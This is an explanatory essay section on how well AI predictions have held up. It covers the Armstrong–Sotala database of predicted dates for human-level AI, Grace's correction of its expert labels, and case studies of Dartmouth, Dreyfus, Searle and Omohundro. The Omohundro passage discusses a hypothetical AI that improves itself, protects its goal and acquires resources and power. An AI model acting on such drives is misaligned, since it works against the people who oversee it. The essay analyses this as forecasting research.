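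In January 2025, Spicer asked in *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?* which other people's predictions to grade. The names on the discussion page include Napoleon, Einstein, Yudkowsky and Christiano.

A larger project on the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's website uses a language model to read ten-year-old discussions from Hacker News, a forum for programmers, and grade the comments for foresight. *Hall of Fame* ranks the commenters by their average grade. The leader averages an A− over 25 grades, with top marks for remarks such as one from 2015 about how browsers would isolate their processes for security. Nobody could have graded so many people by hand, and the commenters weren't famous for their predictions, which is close to what Cowen asked for. But the top of a long ranking will always include some lucky people. A fairer test would be to check whether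 the leaders from one set of years also did well in another.

The model that awards these grades was trained on data that includes the outcomes, so it is as prone to hindsight bias as Arb's graders were when they rated difficulty. Spicer left difficulty out of the experiment, expecting it to be harder to automate. In principle, a language model could do better than people if its training data stopped in 1964. It would reflect what people expected that year but not what happened afterward, and its forecasts could serve as the baseline that all these gradings lack.

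## The database of predicted dates for human-level AI

Graders could score Kurzweil's and the novelists' predictions because many of their dates had passed. Most predictions of human-level AI named years still to come, so nobody could mark them true or false. In 2012 Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, tried an indirect check. If experts know something about when AI will arrive, their dates should roughly agree with one another and differ from laypeople's. They reported in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* that the experts' dates did neither. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that the comparison with laypeople rested on a misread spreadsheet column. A third comparison, with old predictions that had already failed, also turned out to be flawed.

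### Turning 95 statements into 95 dates

The Singularity Institute commissioned and paid for the database. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, including philosophical arguments that machines can't think. Sotala categorised them. Ninety-five of the predictions gave some idea of when to expect human-level AI, which the study defined as a machine with cognitive performance comparable to a person's.

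Very few of the 95 gave a year together with a probability, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single "median" year. Armstrong, in *AI timeline prediction data*, listed his rules:

- If someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year.
- If someone gave a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down.
- If the entry was a survey, he used the answer of the median expert.
- If someone dated only partial AI or superintelligent AI, he used that date without correcting it, because the list had roughly equal numbers of each.

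Phrases such as "within thirty years" required judgement. In a text from 2000, that phrase gives 2030 if it names an end date and 2015, the midpoint, if it describes a range. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts' later re-edit of the data, points out that under these rules AI "in about 100 years" and AI "within about 100 years" could be coded 50 years apart, although the two speakers probably meant much the same thing. The midpoint rule can also turn a vague "within forty years" into a prediction of AI in exactly 20 years. Some of the clustering the study found may therefore come from the coding.

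Armstrong released a second copy of the data without his own estimates and asked readers to decide on their criteria before making theirs. He also left in his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he counted as a non-expert prediction and said he no longer stood by.

### Why experts should be bad at this

Before looking at the dates, Armstrong and Sotala asked whether experts should be expected to be good at predicting them. They drew on research by the psychologists James Shanteau, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein into when experts perform well. Experts do well at tasks that repeat and that they can break into parts, on problems that are fairly predictable, and where they have objective ways to analyse what they see. Above all, they need feedback, preferably immediately, and their performance drops sharply when it is late or missing. A weather forecaster who predicts rain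 for tomorrow, for example, learns within a day whether the forecast was right and can adjust.

Predicting when human-level AI will arrive meets almost none of the conditions for good expert judgement. Nobody had built such a machine or knew its properties, and most experts would get no feedback on their predicted dates. Armstrong and Sotala found only one condition clearly in the experts' favour, which is that everyone expects and tolerates errors.

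A forecaster can make up for some of this by splitting the problem into parts, fitting a model to data, or publishing interim predictions that can be checked sooner. Kurzweil, Hanson and the AI scientist David Waltz had all done something like this, but a surprising number of the others had only reported a feeling. Another common approach was to predict that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain on some measure, such as operations per second. Armstrong and Sotala accepted that people are fairly good at predicting how long hard work will take. But the approach is valid only if AI needs no new ideas, and the people who used it often did not justify that assumption.

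This is a good reason not to defer to an expert's date, but it doesn't imply that the dates are too early or too late. If experts have no special insight into the question, we would expect their answers to vary widely and to reflect whatever habits of thought they share with everyone else.

### What the dates looked like in 2012

Expert predictions were often fifty years apart, and seven of the 95 predicted dates fell after 2100. If two people with similar training give dates fifty years apart, their training can't have produced both.

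Armstrong and Sotala then measured how far ahead each prediction looked. Of the 62 predictions they labeled expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the 33 they labeled non-expert (39%). Grace later discovered that these labels were wrong, but the error doesn't affect the total of 34 out of 95.

A cynical explanation for such a cluster already existed. Twenty years is near enough for the forecaster's work to seem relevant, but far enough away that nobody can disprove the forecast during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala called their figures weak evidence that experts prefer this range. They were more impressed by how similar the graphs for experts and non-experts looked, because this suggested that both groups chose their dates through the same psychological process.

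By 2012, 15 of the predictions had failed, most of them made before the "AI winter", a slump in the field in the 1980s and 1990s. The graph of the failed predictions looked much like the other two, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that recent predictions might well suffer from the same biases.

They compared all these graphs by eye. With groups of 62 and 33, the margin of error on the difference between the two percentages is about 20 points, so experts could have been noticeably less likely than laypeople to predict AI about 20 years away without this being visible in the data.

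### The Maes–Garreau law

The study tested another cynical theory, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Kevin Kelly of the magazine Wired called this a law in 2007 and named it after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Kelly had heard from the roboticist Rodney Brooks that Maes once collected everyone she could find who had publicly predicted uploading, the transfer of a human mind into a computer. She plotted their predicted dates against the years in which they would turn seventy, and the two matched for every person. Nobody kept the data. Kelly did a small search of his own for predictions of the Singularity and found only that many people expected it within their lifetimes.

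Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years before or after the predictor's expected death, so the two researchers concluded that the law was false for their data.

Even the 22% needn't be wishful thinking. A fifty-year-old who can expect to live to eighty, and who gives the unremarkable answer of thirty years, names their expected year of death by coincidence. A better test is whether the answer changes with age. Under the law, a thirty-year-old should say fifty years and a seventy-year-old should say ten. In AI Impacts' version of the data, the correlation between age and predicted time to AI is −0.017, which is practically zero.

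That seems to answer the question for human-level AI, at least among people who make public predictions. Maes's finding about uploading could still be true. As AI Impacts noted, uploading might save a person from death fairly directly, which human-level AI on its own would not, so people are more tempted to predict that uploading will arrive in time to save them.

### AI Impacts edits the data

In 2015 AI Impacts cut the database from 95 predictions to 65. It removed survey results, because a survey's median isn't the same kind of thing as one person's public statement. It also removed duplicates, second predictions by the same person within ten years of the first, entries that seemed to come from a biased search, and some that weren't about general AI. It added a few predictions the original search had missed.

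They also replaced Armstrong's single date with two. The first is the earliest year by which a statement implies that AI is more likely than not to exist, and the second is the latest year at which it implies that AI is still less likely than not to exist. Someone who says that AI will arrive in about 2045 gets 2045 for both. Someone who says that AI won't exist by 2080 gets only the second date, 2080, because they haven't said what they expect after that.

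The method avoids guessing at what people meant, but it produces some odd entries. For example, it records "AI will obviously exist before 3000" as a prediction that AI is more likely than not from 3000, although the speaker may well expect it in 2050. The first kind of date is therefore an upper limit on when people think AI becomes more likely than not.

This work changed the overall results very little. The median was 2030 under Armstrong's rules, both before and after the cuts. With the two-date method, it was 2037 for the year when AI becomes more likely than not, and 2033 for the last year when it is still less likely than not. The averages varied more, from 2040 to 2067, but a few extreme predictions account for much of that. The similar medians are some evidence that the typical date in the 2012 results was not an artefact of Armstrong's judgement calls. They don't indicate whether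 the cluster around 20 years would remain if the predictions were coded differently.

### The misread column

While working with the spreadsheet, Grace looked for a column that separated experts from non-experts, but there wasn't one. She later guessed that she had wanted to repeat the comparison on the edited data. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) worked out what had probably happened.

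Eight columns recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, such as by a causal model, a philosophical argument, or "expert authority". As far as Grace could tell, "expert authority" meant that an expert had relied on intuition and given no further reasons, or that a layperson had relied on experts. The label applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, the same numbers the paper gave for experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had read the column as a list of experts.

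The mistake put some people on both sides of the comparison. I. J. Good, Kurzweil, Brooks and the AI researchers Hans Moravec and Jürgen Schmidhuber each appear at least once as an "expert" and at least once as a "non-expert", depending on whether they gave reasons for the prediction. Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of general AI, counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, a journalist who wrote about a robot for Life magazine in 1970, counted as an expert. Grace found only about ten obviously misplaced entries out of 95, so the column tracks expertise to some extent. But she thought another 30 were dubious for other reasons, and that the result was no longer much evidence about experts.

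Grace didn't have time to classify everyone properly and redo the analysis, so she published the correction to stop people from relying on the finding. Instead, she pointed to the four groups that AI Impacts had used in its edited data. One group is people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the attempt to build a machine with broad human-like abilities, and another is all other AI researchers. Armstrong recalculated his figures for these groups.

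| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers resemble futurists, and both look more optimistic than other AI researchers. As far as the sparse data allowed, Armstrong still saw a clear tendency in every group except "others" to predict human-level AI in 10 to 25 years more often than in other ranges. Grace thought the groups looked fairly different.

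The data are very sparse. The percentages are consistent with groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, in the order of the table. If those were the sizes, the 13% for "others" is one prediction out of eight, and the figures for AGI researchers and other AI researchers are 7 out of 13 and 6 out of 22. A gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in nine.

The same group sizes also allow the comparison that the paper meant to make. Combining the two kinds of researcher gives 13 out of 35 (37%) in the 10–25 year range, and combining the futurists and others gives 8 out of 23 (35%). On this measure the original claim is correct, although nobody had shown it in 2012. But combining the researchers hides a disagreement between them. In the edited data, the median date for predictions since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers.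 Asking whether "experts" resemble laypeople is therefore not very useful, because the answer depends so much on which experts are included.

In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, a post with the same title as Grace's, Sotala said he was embarrassed by the mistake but pleased that sharing the data had let someone catch it. He rejected the suggestion that the mistake also invalidated the paper's overall conclusion. He thought the wide disagreement among experts, the many past predictions that had proved false, and the psychological research on expertise still supported it. The research on expertise never depended on the spreadsheet, but the failed predictions are much weaker evidence than they appear.

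### Does a steady twenty years show bias?

A prediction can only fail once its date has passed. By 2012, a 1990 prediction that human-level AI was ten or twenty years away could have failed, but a prediction that it was fifty years away could not. The failed predictions are therefore bound to be mostly short-term and mostly old.

Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30. By the end of 2010 there is no AI, so all three 10-year predictions have failed, along with two of the 20-year predictions and one of the 30-year ones. The 10-year predictions make up half of the failures but a third of all predictions, even though the mix of predictions was the same each year.

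AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* uses an example like this to reverse the 2012 argument. If people had kept the same habits throughout, the failed predictions should look shorter than the full set, but Armstrong and Sotala found that the two looked alike. Taken at face value, this means that later forecasters made fewer long predictions than earlier ones, and so were not simply repeating them. The effect would be negligible if most predictions were short compared with the time between them, but in the database both are around twenty years. I would hesitate to draw even the reversed conclusion, because there were only 15 failures and the comparison was made by eye.

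A more direct test is to compare old predictions with new ones. AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 placed human-level AI at similar distances into the future. The two distributions differed by at most about 15 percentage points at any distance, which could easily be chance. If the older predictions came from bad methods, this similarity counts somewhat against the newer ones. But most of the predictions in the database were made within twenty years of one another, so the comparison provides little evidence about long-run habits.

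The exceptions are six predictions from before 1980, all of which gave a shorter time to AI than the overall median of 30 years. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of this would be one in 64. These few statements contributed a lot to the field's reputation for hype. Computer scientists surveyed in the same period were less optimistic. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 of them, British and American, when machines would reach adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser (2016), 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. Machines had not reached that level by 2022, so the largest group was right. Armstrong's rules count a survey like this as a single prediction, however many people answered it.

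Even if forecasters really have been saying "twenty years" for decades, this doesn't prove that they were biased. Suppose someone believes that AI has a 3.5% chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it stays away for 19.5 years is

$$0.965^{19.5} \approx 0.5$$

so the median date is always about 20 years off. This person would say 1980 in 1960, 2000 in 1980 and 2032 in 2012, and would be reasoning correctly each time. AI Impacts made the general point that some reasonable beliefs about the date look the same after time has passed.

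The defence only works for someone who is sure of the 3.5%. A forecaster who doesn't know the yearly chance should treat each year without AI as evidence that it is low. Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* describes a model of this kind, which treats each calendar year as one trial with an unknown chance of success. The simplest version is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by taking every possible chance as equally likely. After *n* years without AI, the probability of a further *m* years without it is

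$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

which equals one half when *m* = *n* + 1. The expected wait therefore grows by a year for every year that passes. Counting from 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field, the median wait in 2012 would have been 57 years.

Forecasters don't have to start from such complete ignorance, and progress can offset the passing years. Computers, for example, were vastly faster in 2012 than in 1956. But someone who still predicted human-level AI in "twenty years" after half a century needed either a firm reason for their estimate of the yearly chance or evidence of enough progress to offset the delay, and most of the predictions came with neither.

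Good's own guesses show how hard it is to tell bias from honest revision. In 1962 he guessed that machines would take over the most difficult problems of science in 1978, 16 years away. In 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 24 years away. The wait had grown by eight years after eight years had passed. That could reflect a bias toward keeping AI at a comfortable distance, but it is also the revision that follows from Laplace's rule.

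A third possibility is that forecasters were converging on a particular date, not on a fixed number of years ahead. In *How We’re Predicting AI — or Failing to*, a Less Wrong discussion of the paper, one reader thought that predictions since the 1970s had been settling on a year around 2050 or earlier. Because so many of the predictions were recent, a shared date would make them all seem to be about the same number of years ahead. The reader also suspected that laypeople had taken their dates from experts, which would explain why the two groups looked alike without counting against the experts. Armstrong replied that predictors very rarely cited one another and that most dates seemed to be individual guesses. The reader answered that people absorb ideas from background reading without citing them, and saw no way to test the theory except to wait and see whether experts still said 2040 in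 the 2020s and 2030s.

### Who makes predictions, and about what

The database contains predictions from people who chose to announce a date and whom the searchers found. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions in the edited set came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012, most of which appeared on Less Wrong. The searchers worked for the institute behind Less Wrong, and searchers with contacts in machine learning might have found rather different dates. Muehlhauser advised against drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in the data.

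People who expect AI soon have more reason to go into the field and to talk about it. In *AI Timelines*, AI Impacts staff estimate that the first tendency makes experts' dates decades too early, with a larger bias among AGI researchers. To measure the second, they compared public statements with surveys of similar people, who were answering a question instead of volunteering a view. In the seven comparisons, three surveys gave dates 7, 11 and 23 years later than the statements, one gave a date two years earlier, and three gave dates within the statements' range.

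AI Impacts concluded that surveys give dates up to two decades later than public statements, and about one decade later on average. The comparison was rough, because it relied on small groups and included Kruel's interviews in both the surveys and the statements. The true gap may also be larger, because the dates taken from statements are upper limits, while those from surveys are usually the actual median. Still, if the estimate is about right, people's eagerness to publicise exciting views shifts the typical public date by only about ten years, much less than the fifty-year gaps between individual predictions.

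Some of those gaps may reflect different definitions of "human-level AI" rather than different expectations about the future. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, noted that some forecasters meant almost perfect replicas of people, while others meant software that could undercut a human worker on price without resembling one. Some required consciousness, and some ignored cost. Two people with identical expectations could therefore give very different dates. This weakens the best surviving evidence from 2012, the spread among experts, but it doesn't make the dates more useful to a reader who can't tell which event they refer to.

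Grace dismissed most of the usual complaints about AI predictions as weak, including the Maes–Garreau law and the habit of predicting AI in about twenty years. Her better reasons for doubt were that it wasn't clear people can predict events like this in any field without tools, and that she found little reasoning behind the dates when she looked for it. She still expected the predictions to be somewhat informative, and added that there were few good sources at the time.

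Since then, predicted dates have become earlier, so they have neither stayed a constant number of years away nor remained fixed. AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the year by which they gave this a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2042 in the December 2024 survey, so the wait shrank from 45 years to 18. The answers still depend heavily on wording, as the 2024 date for automating every occupation was 2098. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) put the median date for AGI at 2050 among experts and 2047 among forecasters with strong track records, assuming it arrives before 2100. Forecasters within the rationalist community expect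 much earlier dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 for when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By November 2026, the blogger thezvi saw a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027 in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, though he put the chance of full automation of AI research that year at under 50%.

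## Case studies of famous AI predictions

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines the reasoning behind five well-known predictions, which a tally of predicted dates leaves out. For each, it considers what the author claimed, what the claim rested on, and whether a sensible reader of the time should have believed it. The five cases are the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, Hubert Dreyfus's attack on AI research, John Searle's Chinese room, Kurzweil's 1999 book and Steve Omohundro's argument about "AI drives". The Kurzweil case includes the grades from the nine volunteers.

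The three posted their case studies on Less Wrong in March 2013, after they had submitted the paper. Deadlines had left them no time to collect comments first, and some of the comments would have improved the paper.

### Turning an argument into a prediction

Armstrong and his co-authors counted any statement about future AI that could turn out false as a prediction. They sorted predictions into four types:

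- Timelines give a date, such as Alan Turing's estimate of how well machines would do by 2000 at passing for human in conversation (the Turing test).
- Scenarios say what follows if something happens. For example, a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy would cause mass unemployment.
- Plans say that a method will work, such as building an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan.
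- General statements, which the paper calls "issues and metastatements", are about the whole field or its obstacles. One example is that nobody can build an AI without a new understanding of knowledge itself.

Timelines are the only type of prediction that can be checked as stated. For the other types, the checker may first have to find a claim that events could contradict. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem makes AI impossible. Under the theorem, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has a true sentence it can't prove, but Lucas thought people can see that such sentences are true. His conclusion sets no limit on what a machine could do, so no machine could refute it. Armstrong and colleagues replaced it with a weaker, testable claim that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI.

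They then looked for Lucas's unstated assumptions and found that he treated a running program as if it were a formal system that had already proved everything provable within it. Neither real programs nor people can do that. Someone who disagrees with Lucas can now argue about that one assumption instead of about whether machines can think.

This kind of rewriting is easy to abuse. The three authors cite Schopenhauer's satirical advice to win arguments by broadening an opponent's claims and narrowing one's own.

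They also distinguished progress that needs only "grind", meaning hard work and resources, from progress that needs new ideas, which is less predictable. The AI pioneer John McCarthy thought in 1977 that AI needed both. He wanted "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and told a reporter it would take five to 500 years, according to Muehlhauser.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrated how hard it is to predict when an insight will come by asking how anyone would predict when mathematicians would settle the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory dating from 1859. A proof found with AI settled it in November 2026. This doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the date in 2014. But if machines can find new ideas when people give them enough computing power, some insight resembles grind, and the distinction between the two becomes less useful for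 forecasting.

### Would the trend survive a different history?

Trend models are hard to test because they don't specify causes. In *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models*, Armstrong suggested imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the model would still have worked. One can imagine a different past trend with the same outcome, or the same trend with a different outcome. If either is easy to imagine, the model is wrong or depends on something its author hasn't mentioned.

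Armstrong tested Hanson's model by considering how history could have gone differently. The model treats the growth of human brains, hunting, farming and industry as a series of accelerations. Hanson inferred from their timing and growth rates that another jump would come about three centuries after the industrial revolution, after which the economy would double every week or two. Armstrong thought the ancient Greeks could plausibly have started an industrial revolution, which would have changed the model's inputs. If people had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might have been easier to preserve and slice for copying into a computer, which would have brought the next jump forward without altering any of the earlier growth rates.

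Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns fails in the same way when he applies it to the whole history of life, because a few more asteroids could have delayed evolution by millions of years. Moore's law does much better, because Armstrong could think of few ways to stop chips from improving exponentially in a world that kept its technological civilisation, except perhaps by abolishing the free market. Kurzweil's law also passes if he applies it only to computing.

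Readers had good objections. One asked how to judge whether an imagined history is plausible, since people can imagine impossible things, and Greek industry may be one of them. Another pointed out that early steam engines needed cheap coal and iron that could hold pressure, and that without these, animals walking in circles were a better source of power. A third calculated that moving industry back to ancient Greece would shorten the gap between farming and industry from about 12,000 years to 10,000, which might shift Hanson's forecast by only a decade.

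Armstrong admitted that the test was informal and subjective. It works well for finding hidden assumptions, which is its stated purpose in the 2014 paper. But the paper also concludes, partly from this test, that Kurzweil's general law is "almost certainly in error". That is too strong a conclusion to draw from alternative histories that nobody can check.

### Dartmouth, 1956

John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College working on artificial intelligence. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The group would try to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. The proposers expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems.

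The Dartmouth proposal set out a team, a schedule and a list of goals, so it needed little interpretation. Armstrong and colleagues tried to read it as someone in 1955 would have. The organisers were as close to experts as anyone could be at the time, and some of them had built computers or programming languages. They had divided the problem sensibly and knew that trying every possibility wouldn't work. Computers were already doing calculations that had required skilled people, and nobody had much reason to think that understanding English would be harder.

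The paper concludes that the proposal was both very plausible and very wrong. It attributes the error mainly to the organisers' reliance on everyday concepts. For example, because people use language without effort, it is easy to assume that they know how it works.

"Very wrong" fairly describes the organisers' hopes, but less clearly describes what they wrote. The proposal's goal of an advance on one of several problems was modest, and Armstrong and his co-authors credit the conference with starting research in many parts of AI. They nonetheless graded the proposal as if it had promised to solve every problem it listed.

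A commenter on *AI prediction case study 1* suggested treating the proposal as a project estimate and comparing it with other ambitious projects, such as Japan's failed Fifth Generation computer programme. Planners tend to fit their estimates to the deadline and the budget. The comparison is useful today, but it would have produced mixed results in 1955, when the most famous project on the commenter's list was the Manhattan Project, which had succeeded.

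The paper's remark that machines still couldn't do the tasks is out of date. By 2022 language models could write poems, essays and computer programs and pass entrance exams for graduate schools, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. Schuering and Schmid, in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, say deep learning handles some image and text tasks at human level. The organisers were therefore more right about what machines could do than they seemed in 2014, though decades off on the timing. They were also wrong about the method, since engineers built programs that learned language from examples instead of writing down a precise description of how people use it.

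### Dreyfus, 1965

Dreyfus, a philosopher, attacked the field in a report for the RAND Corporation called "Alchemy and AI". He described a cycle in which early successes led to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulties, and he expected the optimism of 1965 to fade as well. He argued that people use context to resolve ambiguity in language and recognise objects through processes they aren't aware of, while the programs of the time worked quite differently.

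The optimism he attacked was common. In 1957, as Muehlhauser recounts, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

Armstrong and colleagues found Dreyfus astonishingly prescient, often for the right reasons. But he went too far when he wrote that computers might be near the limit of what they could do, and that in the long run researchers would have to think about "non-digital automata". By 2014, ordinary digital computers had beaten people at chess and at the quiz show Jeopardy.

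This is the only case with a proper second opinion. Muehlhauser had suspected that Dreyfus's critics were right, but after reading the RAND report in 2016 he thought Dreyfus was largely correct. He was also more forgiving about the overreach. He took Dreyfus's claims about what was impossible for digital computers to mean computers programmed with the methods of the 1960s, which relied on explicit rules for manipulating symbols. If so, the later success of programs that learn from data doesn't count against Dreyfus. His remark about non-digital machines is harder to excuse, because today's language models run on digital chips.

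The 2014 paper treats the case as a puzzle, since a reader in 1965 had good reason to trust the experts over an outsider. But the experts didn't all agree, and Muehlhauser quotes Shannon, one of the Dartmouth organisers, telling a panel in 1961 that computers and brains worked in very different ways. Shannon suspected that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, in which groups of components shared a function and no single part had a simple job. The paper advises readers to judge an outsider's argument as if someone else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or Warren Buffett, had written it. Readers who imagined that Shannon had written Dreyfus's report would have taken it more seriously.

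A commenter on *AI prediction case study 2* called Dreyfus a stopped clock. If 75% of the items in a dataset belong to class A, a program that always answers "A" will be right 75% of the time without having learned anything. Dreyfus always answered "never", so the commenter saw nothing to learn from him. Armstrong replied that Dreyfus had also got the reasons right. Armstrong's argument is stronger. Saying "never" to everything deserves no credit, but Dreyfus named particular obstacles, any of which could have turned out not to matter.

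Dreyfus has recently become popular again. Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* describes people citing him as the man who foresaw AI's current difficulties, and compares the tone to that of a conspiracy theory. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, use the new tools to examine the limitations of his critique. Schuering and Schmid write that recent advances went beyond even optimistic forecasts. It is hard to see how those advances vindicate Dreyfus, who claimed that computers couldn't cope with ambiguous language. His report has held up well as a diagnosis of the programs of 1965, but as a forecast about computers it looks worse than it did in 2014.

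### Searle, 1980

Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes back answers so good that they think someone inside speaks Chinese, though he understands none of it. He argued that a computer does nothing more than he does in the room, so running a program can't by itself produce understanding.

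This seems to predict nothing, because Searle allowed that a program might behave exactly like a person. Armstrong and colleagues looked instead at the intuitions behind the argument and drew out three claims:

1. Philosophical progress on the gap between manipulating symbols and understanding them may help people design better AI.
2. Researchers who credit simple symbol-manipulating programs with understanding will not succeed with that approach.
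3. A project that builds an AI from brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies the functions of the mind, if all else is equal.

They judged the first two correct, citing the field's move away from symbolic AI since the 1980s, and thought it was too early to judge the third.

The first claim could hardly turn out false, since it is only that progress "may" help. The decline of symbolic AI doesn't support it either, unless philosophers' work on understanding influenced what replaced symbolic AI.

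The second is better, and there is some historical support for reading Searle this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first presented the argument as a reply to claims that programs like those of the Yale researcher Roger Schank literally understood the sentences they responded to. But a commenter on *AI prediction case study 3* objected that symbolic AI failed because researchers couldn't write down all of common sense and the number of possible inferences exploded. Searle hadn't mentioned this complexity, and his argument applies to every program, including those that replaced symbolic AI. Armstrong conceded that he was stretching the argument, and said he had claimed only that these predictions were there, not that they were good.

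The third claim has become the most interesting because its result is now debatable. Rapaport (2026) reports that some people think language models have passed the Turing test and others deny it. Software on ordinary chips has come close enough to passing to cause this dispute, which counts against the claim. A defender could reply that artificial neural networks are themselves brain-like. Searle couldn't accept that defence, since he thought simulating a brain was just running another program. The claim was extracted to make Searle's argument testable, but its wording doesn't settle whether such networks count as brain-like, so it still can't be resolved.

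None of this affects Searle's own argument. He said that behaviour doesn't prove understanding, and better behaviour can't refute him.

### Omohundro, 2008

Omohundro argued that AI systems would tend to develop certain drives that nobody had programmed into them. His example was a superintelligent computer whose only goal is to play good chess. To play better, it would improve itself, protect itself and its goal, and acquire more resources and power.

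Armstrong and colleagues split Omohundro's claim about AI drives into a weak version, that an AI could end up with such drives, and a strong one, that it very likely would. They thought the weak version was almost certainly true, because each step helps the machine play better chess. The strong version needs assumptions that Omohundro hadn't defended.

Omohundro's main claim is that an AI will turn itself into an expected utility maximiser, which gives every outcome a score and always picks the action with the highest average score. He relied on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which implies that others can exploit any agent that doesn't behave this way. For example, an agent might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and pay a penny for each swap to something it prefers. After three swaps, it has the item it started with and has lost three pence.

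The three authors gave several reasons why an AI might not bother to change:

- Calculating the expected utility of every action takes too much computation, so it could only get part of the benefit.
- It might lose something it valued, because a maximiser sacrifices whatever its scores leave out.
- It might lose very little by staying as it was. People buy pointless extended warranties, but few of them go broke through the same trick over and over.
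- A group of agents might agree not to become maximisers for the sake of getting along.

*AI prediction case study 5* also offered humans as a counterexample, since many people turn down powerful careers and make no effort to become more rational. Commenters objected that people have short lives and that learning takes them a lot of effort, which may not be true of an AI. They also argued that someone who gives up some rationality for pleasure is giving up a means to get an end. One commenter compared the argument to claiming that people can't be earning money in order to spend it, because they spend it on trips to Tahiti. The commenters seem right that human behaviour is weak evidence about the strong claim.

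The paper is less careful with a related thesis, that AI will be dangerous unless people program it exceptionally well. It cites as evidence that critics kept proposing easy solutions and the thesis's defenders found a flaw in every one. This shows that the critics hadn't thought hard enough, but the evidence would be more convincing if someone other than the defenders had judged the solutions.

Neither of Omohundro's claims is easy to grade. A single AI that seized resources to play better chess would confirm the weak claim, but no number of harmless systems could refute it. The strong claim is about what most designs would do, so grading it requires agreement on which designs to count. Language models are an awkward test because nobody gives them a goal as simple as winning at chess. The most useful suggestion in the case study was to treat the drives as a simplified model, like supply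 and demand curves in economics. Designers could then explain how and why their own system would depart from it.

### Who chose the cases?

A reader of the preprint announcement pointed out that famous predictions are a biased sample. People remember experts who were spectacularly wrong and outsiders who were surprisingly right. If a group of experts had made cautious forecasts in the 1960s, hardly anyone would know about those forecasts, and the paper wouldn't have included them. Armstrong called this a "very valid point". He added that overconfidence also shows up where selection isn't a problem, as in polls at conferences.

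That reply supports the paper's lesson about overconfidence with other evidence. It does not support the more surprising lesson, that the Dartmouth experts deserved more trust than Dreyfus but predicted less accurately. A single comparison shows that this can happen, but not how often. The paper's claim that models beat expert judgement has a similar problem, because among the five cases it rests mostly on Kurzweil, whose trends held up better than his self-assessment.

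Readers may also take away more than the authors intended. After Wired UK covered the research, a commenter on *Journalist's piece about predicting AI* questioned whether the data favoured philosophers. Armstrong said he would have put it differently. He thought some philosophical arguments about AI were good, such as Omohundro's, but he wouldn't say that of philosophical arguments in general.

The authors also chose how to read each text, and they already knew how three of the four cases had turned out. They held the Dartmouth organisers to their whole list of goals, took Dreyfus's boldest sentences literally, and looked beyond Searle's argument for something he might have got right. Each choice is defensible, but a different one would have changed the verdict. The authors also had interests of their own. Sotala worked with the Singularity Institute, the paper acknowledges the institute's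 support, and Yudkowsky, who worked there, was a leading advocate of the thesis about dangerous AI.

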